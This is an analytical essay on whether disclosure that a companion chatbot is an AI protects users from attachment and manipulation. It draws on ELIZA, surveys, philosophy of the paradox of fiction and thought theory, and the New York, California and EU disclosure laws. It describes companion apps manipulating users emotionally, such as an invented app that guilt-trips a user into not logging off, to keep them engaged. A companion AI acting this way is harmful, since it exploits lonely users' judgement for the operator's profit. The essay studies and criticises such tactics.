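# Whether knowing an AI is artificial protects people from its emotional influence

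## What people know about an AI companion, and the ways it can move them

People have become emotionally involved with conversational computer programs for about as long as such programs have existed. The earliest famous one was ELIZA, written in the 1960s by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His paper *ELIZA* (1966) explains how it worked. The program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence into parts around that word and fitted the parts into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it recognised only "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and returned "What makes you think I hate you". Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell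 me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose. Users likewise credited the program with insight that they had supplied themselves.

Some users of ELIZA were hard to convince that no human was answering, but Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time. Berry and Ciston (2024), who study ELIZA's archives, quote his account from 1967, which says that she knew she was talking to a machine, yet asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences. This is a single anecdote, so it is weak evidence. Her request also doesn't show that she felt the program was listening, since people want privacy when they write in a diary too. Weizenbaum later concluded that a short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", but his secretary is a poor example of this because she knew what she was typing to.

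AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not a company designed them for it. Almost all of these users know they are talking to a machine. It is an open question whether that knowledge limits how attached they become and how far the machine can persuade or manipulate them, or only makes them feel safe.

Some AI companions are dedicated apps, such as Replika and Character.ai. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes how these apps let a user keep up a relationship with a persona, which may copy a real person, come from fiction or follow the user's own specifications. Many people use general assistants such as ChatGPT for the same purpose. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. About half used chatbots,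 one in ten used them for emotional support, and a smaller share used them for companionship. The figures are much higher in *How the World Lives with AI*, by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which runs regular public consultations on AI in about 70 countries. In 2025, 67% of CIP's participants used AI for emotional support at least monthly, and 15% did so daily. CIP gathers its answers through an AI-run discussion platform, which probably attracts people who already use AI a good deal, so Pew's figure is the safer guide for the United States.

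### Four things a user may know

Ruth, an invented user, has talked with a companion app most evenings for a year. One night she types that she is going to bed. The app replies that the evenings are lonely without her and asks her not to leave yet. What Ruth knows about the app may change how this message affects her, but "knows" can mean at least four things here.

Ruth may know that no human is typing, as users generally do. *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) draws on more than a year of research at Data & Society into people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. The participants mostly understood what they were talking to, and they still found comfort in it. Companion laws in California and New York require companies to disclose that the user is not talking to a human. For Ruth, this rules out a lonely stranger writing the replies, but she never imagined there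 was one.

She may also believe that the app has no feelings, though this is disputed. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, reports that most experts see little or no evidence of consciousness in any current chatbot, while some call the evidence inconclusive. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 67% of 254 AI researchers thought an AI able to suffer could exist at some point. Peters also points out that Replika's owners market the app as an empathetic friend that cares, but state on a help page that it is not a sentient being. If Ruth is sure that the app feels nothing, she can dismiss its message about being lonely as false, but if she thinks there is even a small chance that the message is true, closing the app may seem unkind.

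Ruth may also know that a firm built the app for its own purposes, such as keeping her subscription, and that her staying up serves those purposes. Many people seem to judge the company separately from the product. In CIP's data, 55% trusted AI chatbots and about 34% trusted the companies that make them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them trusted a chatbot without trusting its maker. Ruth can likewise distrust the firm and still read the goodnight message as coming from a friend rather than from the firm.

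Finally, she may recognise the tactic in tonight's message, which makes going to bed feel like wronging someone. Oduro lists "discouraging disengagement" among the design patterns that states should restrict. Ruth can know that apps do this and still miss it when it happens. In a national poll from May 2026, 22% of American chatbot users said they had at some time felt manipulated (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). That figure covers only people who noticed something, or thought they did, so it leaves out anyone on whom a tactic worked unnoticed.

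Having one of these pieces of knowledge doesn't mean having the others. Ruth may be certain that no human is there and still wonder whether the app is sad. She may be certain that it isn't sad but never have asked why a company would have it talk about loneliness. She may understand the business model and fail to connect it with tonight's message. She could also believe that the app has feelings and still recognise a guilt trip, just as people can recognise one from a relative.

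People can also know something without thinking about it. Ruth would answer every question about the app correctly at noon, but at eleven at night, when she is tired and halfway through reading a message about loneliness, she is thinking about the message. Background knowledge is what she would answer if asked, and attended knowledge is what she has in mind as she reads. A reminder is a notice, repeated during use, that the companion is an AI. It tells most users nothing new, but it can turn background knowledge into attended knowledge.

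Paying attention may not be enough either. Peters separates explicit attitudes, which people can report, from implicit ones, which show up in behaviour. For example, a user might sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious but feel guilty after insulting one. Nobody knows how often this happens, because studies of whether people think AI is conscious have relied on self-report alone. If it is common, Ruth could read the reminder, agree with all of it and still feel just as bad about leaving.

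### Attachment, persuasion and manipulation

Attachment is a lasting bond: a person seeks the companion out, relies on it for comfort and suffers when she loses it. Persuasion changes what a person believes or intends to do by means of messages that offer reasons, evidence or appeals. Manipulation exploits a weakness in her judgement, or goes round her judgement altogether, instead of giving her good grounds. (Philosophers disagree about where exactly it begins.)

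A defense that protects Ruth from one of these influences may not protect her from another. Persuasion usually relies on claims, which a listener can discount if she distrusts the source. Attachment can grow without any claim worth doubting. The app has asked Ruth about her day for a year, and in that time it has never told her anything she should have rejected. CIP found that one in five people would rely on emotional support from an AI even knowing that it is not "genuine". The question was hypothetical, but the result suggests that for some people the comfort does not depend on believing that anyone is offering it.

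Knowing the tactic helps people deal with manipulation. Knowing that the source is not human may hardly matter, since a guilt trip has the same structure whether it comes from a person or a machine. Habits that help against false information are less useful here. Two thirds of the users in Rainie and Anderson's poll checked a chatbot's accuracy against other sources. Ruth can do that with a claim about sleep medication, but not with "don't leave just yet", because it makes no factual claim.

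A weaker feeling also doesn't always mean a weaker influence on behavior. A notice on the screen might make the goodnight message sting less, yet Ruth might still stay another forty minutes. Or she might feel dreadful and still log off on time.

An experiment on advice gives some reason to distinguish between the two. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 US adults how capable ChatGPT was of consciousness and twenty other mental states, including planning, reasoning, happiness and fear. The participants also answered forty questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw a choice presented as ChatGPT's, which the researchers had taken from earlier participants, and could change their own. They switched 58% of the time when the advice contradicted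 their answer.

Participants who credited ChatGPT with more consciousness also reported trusting its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. But they did not take its advice more often: the correlation between consciousness ratings and advice-taking was slightly negative, at −0.10, and the statistical analysis gave strong evidence against a positive one. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent did take its advice more often, as did people who reported more trust. A researcher who measured only trust would have wrongly concluded that seeing a mind in ChatGPT made people follow its advice on this task. The task was a quiz about populations, which is very different from a companion's plea at bedtime, and the study measured beliefs that people already had without trying to change them.

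### What people take an AI to be

When Ruth reads a notice that says "this is an AI," she learns what kind of thing the app is. What she concludes from that depends on what she believes AIs are like, and people's beliefs about this vary widely.

In a US survey that Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published in 2024, about two thirds of participants gave ChatGPT at least some chance of having conscious experience. In the advice experiment, which Colombatto and colleagues ran in the summer of 2024, 57% did. But half of the participants in that experiment chose 6 or lower on a scale from 1 (clearly no conscious experience) to 100.

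CIP's international figure needs similar care. Shevlin describes a 2025 survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries in which roughly a third had at some point believed their chatbot to be conscious. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 1,023 people answered this question and that 36.3% of them had experienced moments when an AI seemed genuinely conscious or understanding. Feeling understood by an AI is much weaker than believing it is conscious, and a momentary impression is weaker than a belief, so CIP's headline that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious goes further than the question allows.

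Agnew's data on what would convince people that an AI is conscious may matter more for companions. About 58% found spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity at least somewhat convincing, and 54% said the same of learning and adaptation over time, compared with only 36.5% for statements of empathy. A companion that remembers Ruth's sister and asks about her unprompted gives Ruth the more convincing signs every evening, and these work against a one-line notice that it is artificial.

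A more direct question produced a lower figure. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, asked a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults in late 2024 whether sentient AIs already exist. Seventeen per cent said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure, so more than half did not rule it out.

It is unclear whether experience with AI corrects such beliefs. Pauketat and colleagues also surveyed 1,510 people through Prolific, an online recruitment platform whose members had used AI more, and only 11% answered yes. But in Colombatto and Fleming's 2024 survey, according to the review *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, people more familiar with AI credited it with more consciousness. Companion users may be especially inclined to see a chatbot as a person. *Digital Companionship* (2025) found that Replika users rated their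 chatbot higher on personhood than ChatGPT users did, at 3.53 against 2.30. A single survey cannot show whether the app encourages this impression or attracts people already inclined to it.

It is also hard to tell what people mean when they say a chatbot is conscious. Peters distinguishes ten attitudes that could explain this answer. A Replika user might be saying what she thinks the interviewer expects, or siding with other fans of the app. She might be playing along, as a reader does with a character in a novel, or treating the app as conscious in case it is. Or she might believe it, with or without good reason, and in rare cases the belief is a delusion. Shevlin makes a simpler distinction between ironic attributions, which people do not mean literally, and unironic ones, which they would stand by if pressed, and adds that many companion users may not know which kind theirs are.

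The word "AI" brings different things to mind for different people. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the first technology that came to mind was chatbots for 29% of people, robots and science fiction for 8%, and search engines for 3%. First associations are weak evidence of what people believe about a machine's inner life, but someone who thinks of a search engine and someone who thinks of *The Terminator* are unlikely to interpret a notice that their companion is an AI in the same way.

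The notice gives Ruth a reason to discount the plea if she thinks of an AI as a program that predicts text, but not if she suspects that an AI might have some kind of inner life. In that case, she may even find the plea harder to refuse, since a being that exists only inside an app, with nobody else to talk to, could seem lonelier than a person.

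## The view that disclosure protects because emotion depends on belief

Many feelings end when a person learns that the belief behind them was false. A man who is furious with a friend for missing dinner calms down when he hears that she was in hospital. If Ruth's feelings for her AI companion also depend on a belief, such as that it misses her when she logs off, then telling her the truth should change how she feels. This is the main reason to expect identity disclosure (telling people that they are dealing with an AI) to protect them.

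### Emotions that need a belief

Belief-based theories of emotion generalize this observation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotional Responses to Fiction*, they hold that an emotion about something requires a belief about how that thing affects our well-being. For instance, a person feels fear only if she believes that something around her could harm her or someone she cares about.

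Martha Nussbaum, in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*, defends a strong version of this view, in which an emotion is itself a judgement that something outside our control matters a great deal. She describes flying home from Dublin while her mother was dying and feeling angry at the flight attendants for smiling as if everything were normal. The anger faded quickly once she reflected that they meant no offence. Her fear for her mother would likewise have turned to relief if the medical news had turned out to be wrong. On her account, anger requires believing that someone did damage, that it was serious, that they did it willingly and that punishing them would be right. If someone gives up one of these beliefs, their anger should change or fade.

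The case for disclosure needs only a weaker claim, that the emotion cannot survive without the belief. If the belief were just one of several possible causes of the emotion, removing it might leave the emotion in place.

The philosopher Colin Radford applied the idea to pity. In Radford and Weston's *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (1975), he imagines having a drink with a man who tells a harrowing story about his sister, then says that he has no sister and made the story up. According to Radford, the listener can no longer feel harrowed, and may be embarrassed at having believed it. In another example, an actor writhes and moans to show a friend how well he can imitate agony. She won't be moved to tears as long as she is sure that he is acting, though after a while she may start to wonder.

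A companion app's message about lonely evenings may be like the story about the sister, in that it describes suffering that nobody experiences. If Ruth pities the app because she believes it is lonely, she should stop pitying it when she learns that it isn't.

Other emotions need other beliefs, however. Gratitude seems to need the belief that someone meant well, but being sorry to lose something needs only the belief that it mattered. Radford mentions a man who is sorry and depressed when his car is stolen and wrecked, although he feels nothing for the car. Similarly, a user who is certain that her companion is only software could be miserable when the company shuts it down. A belief-based theory gives no reason to call her confused, because she has lost something she valued.

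Some experiments support the link between belief and feeling. Cova and Teroni (2016), in *Is the Paradox of Fiction Soluble in Psychology?*, describe one by Pascal Vrticka, David Sander and Patrik Vuilleumier, who showed people emotional pictures. Participants treated the scenes in three ways: as real situations they were in, as staged scenes from a film or television programme, and as real while trying to hide their feelings. They reported much weaker feelings when they treated the scenes as staged than when they hid their reactions. But the researchers had told them to reinterpret the pictures, so some may have reported what they thought the instruction called for.

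Two other teams gave people the same clips or texts and changed only the label, "real" or "fictional". Friend (2022), in *Emotion in Fiction*, says that people in both studies reported less intense emotion when sad material was labelled "fictional". On bodily measures, one team found no difference, and the other found a weaker skin response to "fiction". So people still felt sad when they were told the material was fictional.

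### The paradox of fiction

If pity needs the belief that someone is suffering, it is hard to explain why people cry at novels and plays. Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of fiction, and usually state it as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. We feel genuine emotions for fictional characters.
2. We do not believe that fictional characters exist.
3. We feel genuine emotions only for things that we believe to exist.

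A reader who weeps for Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, seems to show that the first two claims are true, and together they rule out the third. (A careful version of the third claim also allows for things that used to exist or might come to exist, since people grieve for the dead and fear future disasters.)

A similar puzzle arises with AI companions. Ruth knows the program exists, and she feels sorry for it even though she may not believe that anyone in it is lonely.

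The main views about how companions affect people differ over which claim to give up. Thought theorists deny that emotion needs belief, because they think vividly imagining someone's suffering can be enough. Philosophers who explain fiction as make-believe deny that what we feel for a character is ordinary pity or fear. Psychologists who think people respond socially to machines by reflex would also deny that emotion needs belief, because they think a voice or a friendly sentence triggers the response whatever the person believes. Hardly anyone denies that we know characters are unreal. Radford points out that adults watching *Romeo and Juliet* don't climb on stage to stop Mercutio from being killed.

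The argument for disclosure needs the claim that emotion depends on belief, or something close to it.

Radford's own answer supports the view that disclosure protects people less than his story about the sister does. He thought that we really feel for characters even though we know all along that they don't exist, and that this makes us inconsistent and "so incoherent". He compared it to a tennis player who sees his shot heading for the net and jumps to lift it over, knowing that the jump can't help. He rejected several other explanations, including that we forget we are watching a play. He also rejected the idea that our tears are really for actual people who have suffered as Anna did, because we weep for her.

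Philosophers disagree about what kind of inconsistency Radford meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, for Radford, a reader both believes and doesn't believe that the character exists. Friend argues that Radford never stated the three claims and never held that every emotion requires a belief. On her reading, he was applying the norm that it is correct to feel an emotion only if its object exists. Someone who learned that the man in the bar had no sister and said "I know she doesn't exist, but I still pity her" would be knowingly breaking this norm. Radford thought that people who pity Anna Karenina do the same. Friend's reading fits Radford's paper better, because he says there that we can weep for Mercutio without ever believing that he is real.

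In a reply printed with Radford's essay, Michael Weston thought the two situations were too different for one rule to cover both. A listener in a bar takes the story for a report, but nobody reads a novel that way, so a reader has no false belief to lose. Pity for a character is a response to a work of art, so it may not need belief, even though pity for a supposed real person does.

The effect of disclosure on a companion user depends on which of these situations the user is in. Someone who falls for a "woman" on a dating site and then discovers that a chatbot wrote every message is in the position of Radford's listener, because he has learned something that should change his feelings. Ruth knew the app was an AI when she downloaded it, so she is closer to a person in a theatre who knows from the start that the play is fiction and cries anyway.

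Even so, Radford's discussion of the theatre gives some support for reminders. He notes that if a stagehand creeps on during a scene to remove a chair that should have gone earlier, the audience's response collapses, even though everyone already knew it was a play. He also observes that people don't keep reminding themselves that they are watching a play unless they want to reduce its effect on them. A notice in the middle of a conversation could affect Ruth in the same way, but the effect might not last, since a good play can absorb its audience again a minute later.

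### Whether emotion needs belief after all

Many philosophers now think that the paradox came from a mistaken theory of emotion. In *Responding to Fiction with Emotion and Imagination*, Stecker (2010) writes that the paradox dates from the heyday of cognitive theories, which tie emotion to belief or judgement, and that "virtually no one accepts" the belief requirement now. People pity the long dead and fear earthquakes that may never happen. His most damaging example for the disclosure view is a man with an extreme phobia of snakes who fears a plastic replica even though he knows it is one. If fear can persist despite such knowledge, feelings for an AI companion might too.

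Katherine Tullmann and Wesley Buckwalter argued in 2014 that the three claims don't conflict. As Cova and Teroni explain their argument, "exist" can mean several things, such as being a concrete object or being more than imaginary. Tullmann and Buckwalter went through the leading theories of emotion and found that none requires the kind of belief in existence that readers lack about fictional characters. On this view, a person can feel real pity for Anna Karenina and believe she never lived, without contradiction.

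Cova and Teroni reply that the best support for the belief requirement comes from how people ordinarily react, not from a theory. People feel sad when they hear that a neighbour's aunt is in a foreign prison, and they stop when they learn that the neighbour has no aunt. If they stayed sad, others would think that something was wrong. Any account of emotion has to explain this pattern, and rejecting an old theory doesn't explain it. The requirement may also hold only for some emotions. Chocolate shaped like faeces disgusts people who know it is chocolate, but it is much harder for people to feel sad about an aunt they know doesn't exist.

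The same researchers asked 200 Americans whether a person must believe that someone exists in order to feel for them. Only 37% said yes to one wording and 28% to another, although participants rated the idea as fairly intuitive. Most of those who disagreed pointed to novels and films. The survey measured opinions about emotion, so it can't settle how emotion works, but it suggests that people don't strongly expect knowing the truth to stop them feeling.

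Cova and Teroni's own explanation is the most useful one for AI companions. They propose that emotions rest on other mental states, which differ from case to case. Sadness about the neighbour's aunt rests on a belief, so it ends when the belief does. Sadness about Anna Karenina may rest on imagining her, or on a belief about what happens in the novel, and neither changes when someone points out that she isn't real. If this is right, a notice that the companion is artificial could end one user's pity but not another's, even if both had typed the same words to the same app.

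### The argument for disclosure

The argument that disclosure protects people has three premises:

1. A companion moves people because they take it for someone who cares about them.
2. Telling them that it is an AI corrects this belief.
3. The correction reaches their feelings and their conduct.

If all three are true, disclosure should make people less attached to a companion and harder to exploit.

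Very few users think a human is typing, so if their emotion depends on believing that someone cares, it must rest on the weaker belief that something in the app cares. Some users probably believe this, since many of the Americans Pauketat and colleagues surveyed did not rule out sentient AI. But other users may want a place to put their thoughts at the end of the day, or may enjoy the conversation, and a companion could move them even if they don't believe it cares.

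The inference from "it is an AI" to "it doesn't care about me" is also weaker than it looks, because it depends on what the user thinks AIs are like. Dog owners know their dogs aren't human but don't conclude that the dogs are indifferent to them.

Even a successful correction may not get as far as Ruth's feelings, as Stecker's example of the plastic snake shows, and changing her feelings may not change what she does. Part of what brings her back each evening may be habit. She may also have nobody else to talk to. (Critics add that reminding a lonely person of this could do her harm.)

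Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has defended his state's reminders with a different version of the argument. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* (2025), he accepts that users know they are talking to an AI, but says that "you start to treat it like it is a human" and that a reminder "interrupts that process" of becoming attached. On this version, the reminder works by making users think about what they already know, so it doesn't matter that almost nobody is mistaken about the app. The argument still assumes that a feeling will yield once the person thinks about the fact, but the man with the phobia backs away from the snake even while he is thinking about the fact that it is plastic.

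### Honesty and autonomy

People may have a right to the truth even if it makes no difference to how they feel. Suppose a dealer sells a copy of a painting as the original, and the buyer would have loved it just as much if he had known. The dealer has still wronged the buyer, because the buyer was entitled to decide for himself whether to spend his money on a copy.

Users of an AI companion give it their evenings and their secrets, and they are entitled to decide whether to give these to a machine. A company that lets someone believe she has found a human friend takes that decision away from her, and if it profits from her mistake, it is deceiving her for money. No experiment on attachment could refute this argument, because it doesn't depend on any claim about attachment.

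On its own, though, the argument supports less repetition than New York requires. A clear statement at the start informs Ruth, and a reminder three hours later tells her nothing new. Honesty might instead require telling her more. Ruth could reasonably want to know that the company earns more when she stays up late, and that it designed the goodnight message to keep her there. Telling her this would be intent disclosure, which means telling a person what a system is trying to get them to think or do, and how. A company could also be completely honest and still have users who can't bring themselves to log off.

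### What the laws require

New York's rule took effect on 5 November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), which contains its text, requires a "clear and conspicuous" notice at the start of any interaction with an AI companion. This opening notice need not be given more than once a day, but if an interaction continues, the notice must be repeated at least every three hours. It must state, in speech or writing, that "the user is not communicating with a human". The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, but users cannot sue under it.

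If Ruth lived in New York and talked to her companion for an hour each evening, she would see one notice when she opened the app and none when the companion asked her not to leave. Someone who talks all day with short breaks might see more, but Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out that the law doesn't say when one interaction ends and another begins. Companies therefore have some room to decide whether a break restarts the three-hour clock.

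An earlier bill, on the New York State Senate website, would have required a notice calling the companion a computer program and adding, in capital letters, that "it is unable to feel human emotion". The enacted text has no such sentence, although Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* describes the law as if it did. The omission matters a great deal to the argument from belief, because pity depends on believing that someone in the app is lonely. The missing sentence addressed that belief, whereas the notice New York adopted denies something that few users believed.

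The reminder may also have a purpose unrelated to belief. The governor's announcement, published by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists it under the heading "Interrupt extended use". Any message that stops the conversation might do that, including a reminder to drink water. If reminders do shorten sessions, researchers will have to compare them with a neutral interruption before attributing the effect to the disclosure about AI.

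California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must notify adults that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them they are dealing with an AI, and remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Companies must also report to regulators each year, according to Mondaq.

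Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they are told they are dealing with an AI, no later than the first interaction. The duty does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Article 50 covers many kinds of AI systems and sets no interval for repeating the information.

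The European rule and California's rule for adults therefore target people who might mistake an AI for a person. A company could argue that neither requires it to tell Ruth anything, since she chose an app that presents itself as an AI. New York requires the notice whether or not anyone is likely to be fooled. The argument from false belief supports the European and Californian rules well, but justifying New York's reminders requires something like Bores's argument from attention.

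Some newer proposals rely less on telling people what they are talking to. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would restrict what chatbots can do with minors, especially on mental health topics, and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) names Bores as the bill's sponsor and calls its restrictions among the strictest in the country. The New York State Senate's *2025-A9317*, a separate bill, would require companion chatbots to carry a warning.

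### What the view predicts

If emotion depends on belief, people who think an AI wrote a message should feel less in response than people who think a human wrote the same words. The difference should be largest for emotions that must be directed at someone, such as pity, guilt and gratitude, and small for amusement, since a joke can be funny whoever wrote it. Disclosure should also reduce emotion more in people who assume that an AI feels nothing than in people who suspect that it might feel something.

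The view predicts that people who know from the start that a companion is an AI will become less attached to it than people who think it is human. Reminders should weaken the attachment further for users who had stopped thinking about this, but do little for those who hadn't. Telling users that the app has no feelings should work better than telling them only that it isn't human. But some attachment should remain even when users know all this, because a user can rely on an app because it calms her down, and miss it when it is gone, without believing anything false about it.

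How much disclosure weakens a message should depend on what the listener has to take on trust. A sound argument about sleep medication contains the same reasons whether a doctor or a program writes it, so disclosure shouldn't weaken it much. "I went through this myself, and it gets better" should lose most of its force, because the listener now knows that the speaker had no such experience. Disclosure might also change how reliable people think the speaker is. They might doubt everything an AI tells them, but they could just as easily trust it more if they think machines are better informed than people.

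If emotion depends on belief, manipulation that relies on a user believing someone will be hurt should fail when she doesn't believe it. If she is sure that nobody is lonely when she closes the app, the message "the evenings are lonely without you" should give her no reason to stay. Knowing what the app is should protect her much less from a message such as "before you go, there's something I never told you about your sister", which works through curiosity. She can know exactly what the app is and still be curious about what it will write next.

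## The view that a thought is enough to cause an emotion

Ruth can be certain that nobody is lonely when she closes her companion app and still imagine somebody who is. According to thought theory, imagining that person may be enough to make her feel sorry. If so, emotion doesn't require belief, and we lose the main reason to expect that telling people an AI is artificial will protect them.

Peter Lamarque, a philosopher of literature, first stated the theory explicitly in a 1981 article, "How Can We Fear and Pity Fictions?". In *The Philosophy of Horror* (1990), Noël Carroll used it to explain why people fear monsters they know are made up.

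### From a sentence to a feeling

Carroll uses "thought" to mean having something in mind without being committed to its truth. A belief can have the same content, but it includes that commitment. For example, a woman reading a thriller in bed has the thought that there is a burglar downstairs, whereas a woman who has just heard a window break believes it.

Carroll's main example is a person standing near a precipice. Her footing is secure, nobody is around to push her and she doesn't intend to jump. She imagines going over the edge and feels a sudden chill. She doesn't believe she is about to fall, so he concludes that the thought of falling caused the chill.

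A critic could answer that anyone near a cliff is in a little danger and may half believe that they are. Another of his examples avoids this problem by asking readers to imagine a hand passing through the meshing gears of a machine, of a kind they never come across. People may shudder at this, or even grip their own hand, with no machine in sight.

On this view, fiction works the same way. A sentence or an image brings a thought to mind, the audience dwells on what the thought describes, and this causes the emotion. The audience never has to believe the sentence is true, so knowing that the book is a novel doesn't prevent the emotion.

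Lamarque uses "thought" broadly to include mental images, fantasies and suppositions. *The Fiction of Paradox* (Moyal-Sharrock, 2008) criticises his theory but quotes him at length on what makes a thought powerful. Lamarque says that some thoughts are more vivid than others, and that people can reflect on the same thought with more or less involvement. He adds that what frightens us is often a cluster of thoughts rather than a single one. In his theory, an emotion counts as a response to the fiction only if the thoughts come from the fiction's sentences and match them in content.

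Carroll finds further evidence in what people do when a horror film becomes too much. They look away from the screen or start worrying about their car payments, while half watching to see when the frightening part is over. These tactics make sense if the fear comes from having the monster in mind, but would be odd if it came from believing in the monster, because looking away does nothing to change a belief. Frightened viewers also tell themselves that it's only a film. They already knew that, so if this helps, it is probably by turning their attention to the actors and the make-up.

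### Why learning the truth can still end a feeling

In Radford's example, a man in a bar tells a story about his sister, and his listener stops feeling harrowed on learning that she never existed. Thought theorists have to explain why the feeling stops. Carroll suggests that resentment or embarrassment at being fooled replaces it. Readers of novels already know that the story is invented, so they don't feel fooled.

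To test this view, Carroll imagines a psychologist who tells people stories and asks how they feel, without saying whether the stories are true. A participant might call one story very sad and then ask whether it happened. If the psychologist says no, the participant has no reason to take back her answer, because nobody has fooled her and the story was still sad.

This explanation doesn't cover every case. Suppose a hospital calls the wrong family with news of a death, then calls back ten minutes later to apologise. The family's grief ends, though nobody lied to them and they may be too relieved to resent anything. Their grief seems to have depended on a belief. Thought theorists can accept this, since they claim only that a thought can be enough for an emotion. Other emotions may still depend on beliefs, as Cova and Teroni proposed.

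### What the emotion is about

Lamarque wrote that our fear and pity for fictions are "directed at thoughts in our minds". Taken literally, this sounds wrong, because readers say they pity Anna Karenina, and a thought can't suffer. Moyal-Sharrock considers this objection fatal. She cites the philosopher Robert Yanal, who pointed out that shuddering at an abstract thought is very different from shuddering when "Mrs Bates" enters the bathroom in *Psycho*.

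Carroll answers by separating the act of thinking from its content. The woman near the precipice is afraid of plummeting through space, which is what her thought describes, not of the mental event itself. Similarly, a reader of *Dracula* is horrified by the idea of a being with the properties the novel gives the Count, such as his fangs. She can be horrified without believing that such a being exists.

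In his own answer, Lamarque distinguishes two perspectives, as Contesi explains in *Peter Lamarque*. From inside the story, the reader pities Anna, because the reader is imagining a particular woman with that name and that fate. From outside it, the reader is not committed to the existence of any such woman, so strictly speaking the reader doesn't pity Anna, although the pity is real.

Stecker complains that Lamarque doesn't keep to one account of what the emotion is about. Lamarque first says that a man watching a film about a green slime fears the imagined slime, and later that the man fears being attacked by some slime or other. In Anna's case, he says that the reader pities one definite person. Stecker thinks that if the feeling is pity at all, we might as well call it pity for the character. He also thinks that the argument about what to call the feeling hides a good deal of agreement.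 Both Lamarque and Kendall Walton, who explains fiction as make-believe, accept that vividly imagining Anna's suffering causes strong feelings that are physically much like pity.

For Ruth, this agreement matters more than the name, since all she has to do is imagine vividly that the app is lonely.

### Whether a thought is strong enough

Moyal-Sharrock asks why anyone would bother to write novels if a thought were enough to cause an emotion. The sentence "Anna Karenina is suicidal" does not move a person who has never heard of her. Readers weep because Tolstoy spent hundreds of pages showing them her life, and no summary has the same effect. Lamarque says that the thought must be vivid, but Moyal-Sharrock replies that he is crediting the thought with an effect of the writing.

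Stecker makes a similar point with an invented opening to a novel, in which a drought has lasted three years and a man called Jim is starving but worries more about his children. Readers understand this but feel very little. They may feel much more after several chapters about Jim's family, once they are imagining his suffering rather than just noting it.

These examples show that a bare thought is often too weak, but Lamarque never said that every thought would be enough. Good writing could move people by making their thoughts vivid. Moyal-Sharrock's own examples also suggest that belief adds less than one might expect. She feels more for Desdemona's death in *Othello* than for the death of her neighbour's sister, because she knows Desdemona far better. Her husband fought in Vietnam, and Tolstoy's descriptions of war later made him feel more deeply about combat than he ever had before, even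 in battle.

She argues more convincingly that some emotions need no thought at all. A monster's sudden appearance can startle viewers before they know what it does, and film music makes them anxious without giving them any information. If she is right, thought theory is incomplete. But feeling sorry that somebody is lonely, unlike being startled, requires at least some idea of a lonely person.

Perhaps the theory's biggest problem, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Fiction*, is that it remains puzzling why a thought should move anyone who knows it is false. The film theorist Murray Smith asks people to imagine gripping a sharp blade while someone pulls it out of their hand. Many will shudder, which is good evidence that thoughts cause feelings but doesn't explain why. Carroll suggests the reason is evolutionary, since animals that are easily frightened,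 even by imagined dangers, are quicker to defend themselves.

### Whether it is irrational to be moved by a thought

In 1982, Radford replied to Lamarque that thought theory only moves the problem. If the thought of the slime frightens a viewer who knows the slime can't hurt him, his fear is as irrational as before.

Carroll denies that the viewer's fear is irrational. It would be if the viewer believed both that the slime existed and that it didn't, but he doesn't hold both beliefs. Someone who lives in terror of Martians is irrational because he believes they exist. Carroll thinks people are simply built to be moved by ideas, and that the practice of fiction relies on this. He does allow that a person could indulge in fiction irrationally, by letting it interfere with practical pursuits.

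Gendler and Kovakovich (2006), in *Genuine Rational Fictional Emotions*, go further and argue that the capacity is useful. They reject what they call the Coordination Condition, roughly the claim that nobody can have a genuine and rational emotion toward a character she believes to be purely fictional. Part of their case draws on research by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. As the philosopher Todd describes it, this research appears to show that people reason successfully about their own future choices only if they respond emotionally and physically to the outcomes they imagine.

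Suppose a woman is offered a job abroad. She imagines a Sunday evening there, a thousand miles from any of her friends, and her heart sinks. The evening hasn't happened, and it never will if she turns the job down. If she could only have feelings about things she believed were real, she would have to move abroad to find out how much she minded being away from her friends. People who can feel things about imagined situations will also feel things about invented ones, and it would be strange to call the same ability rational in the first case but defective in the second.

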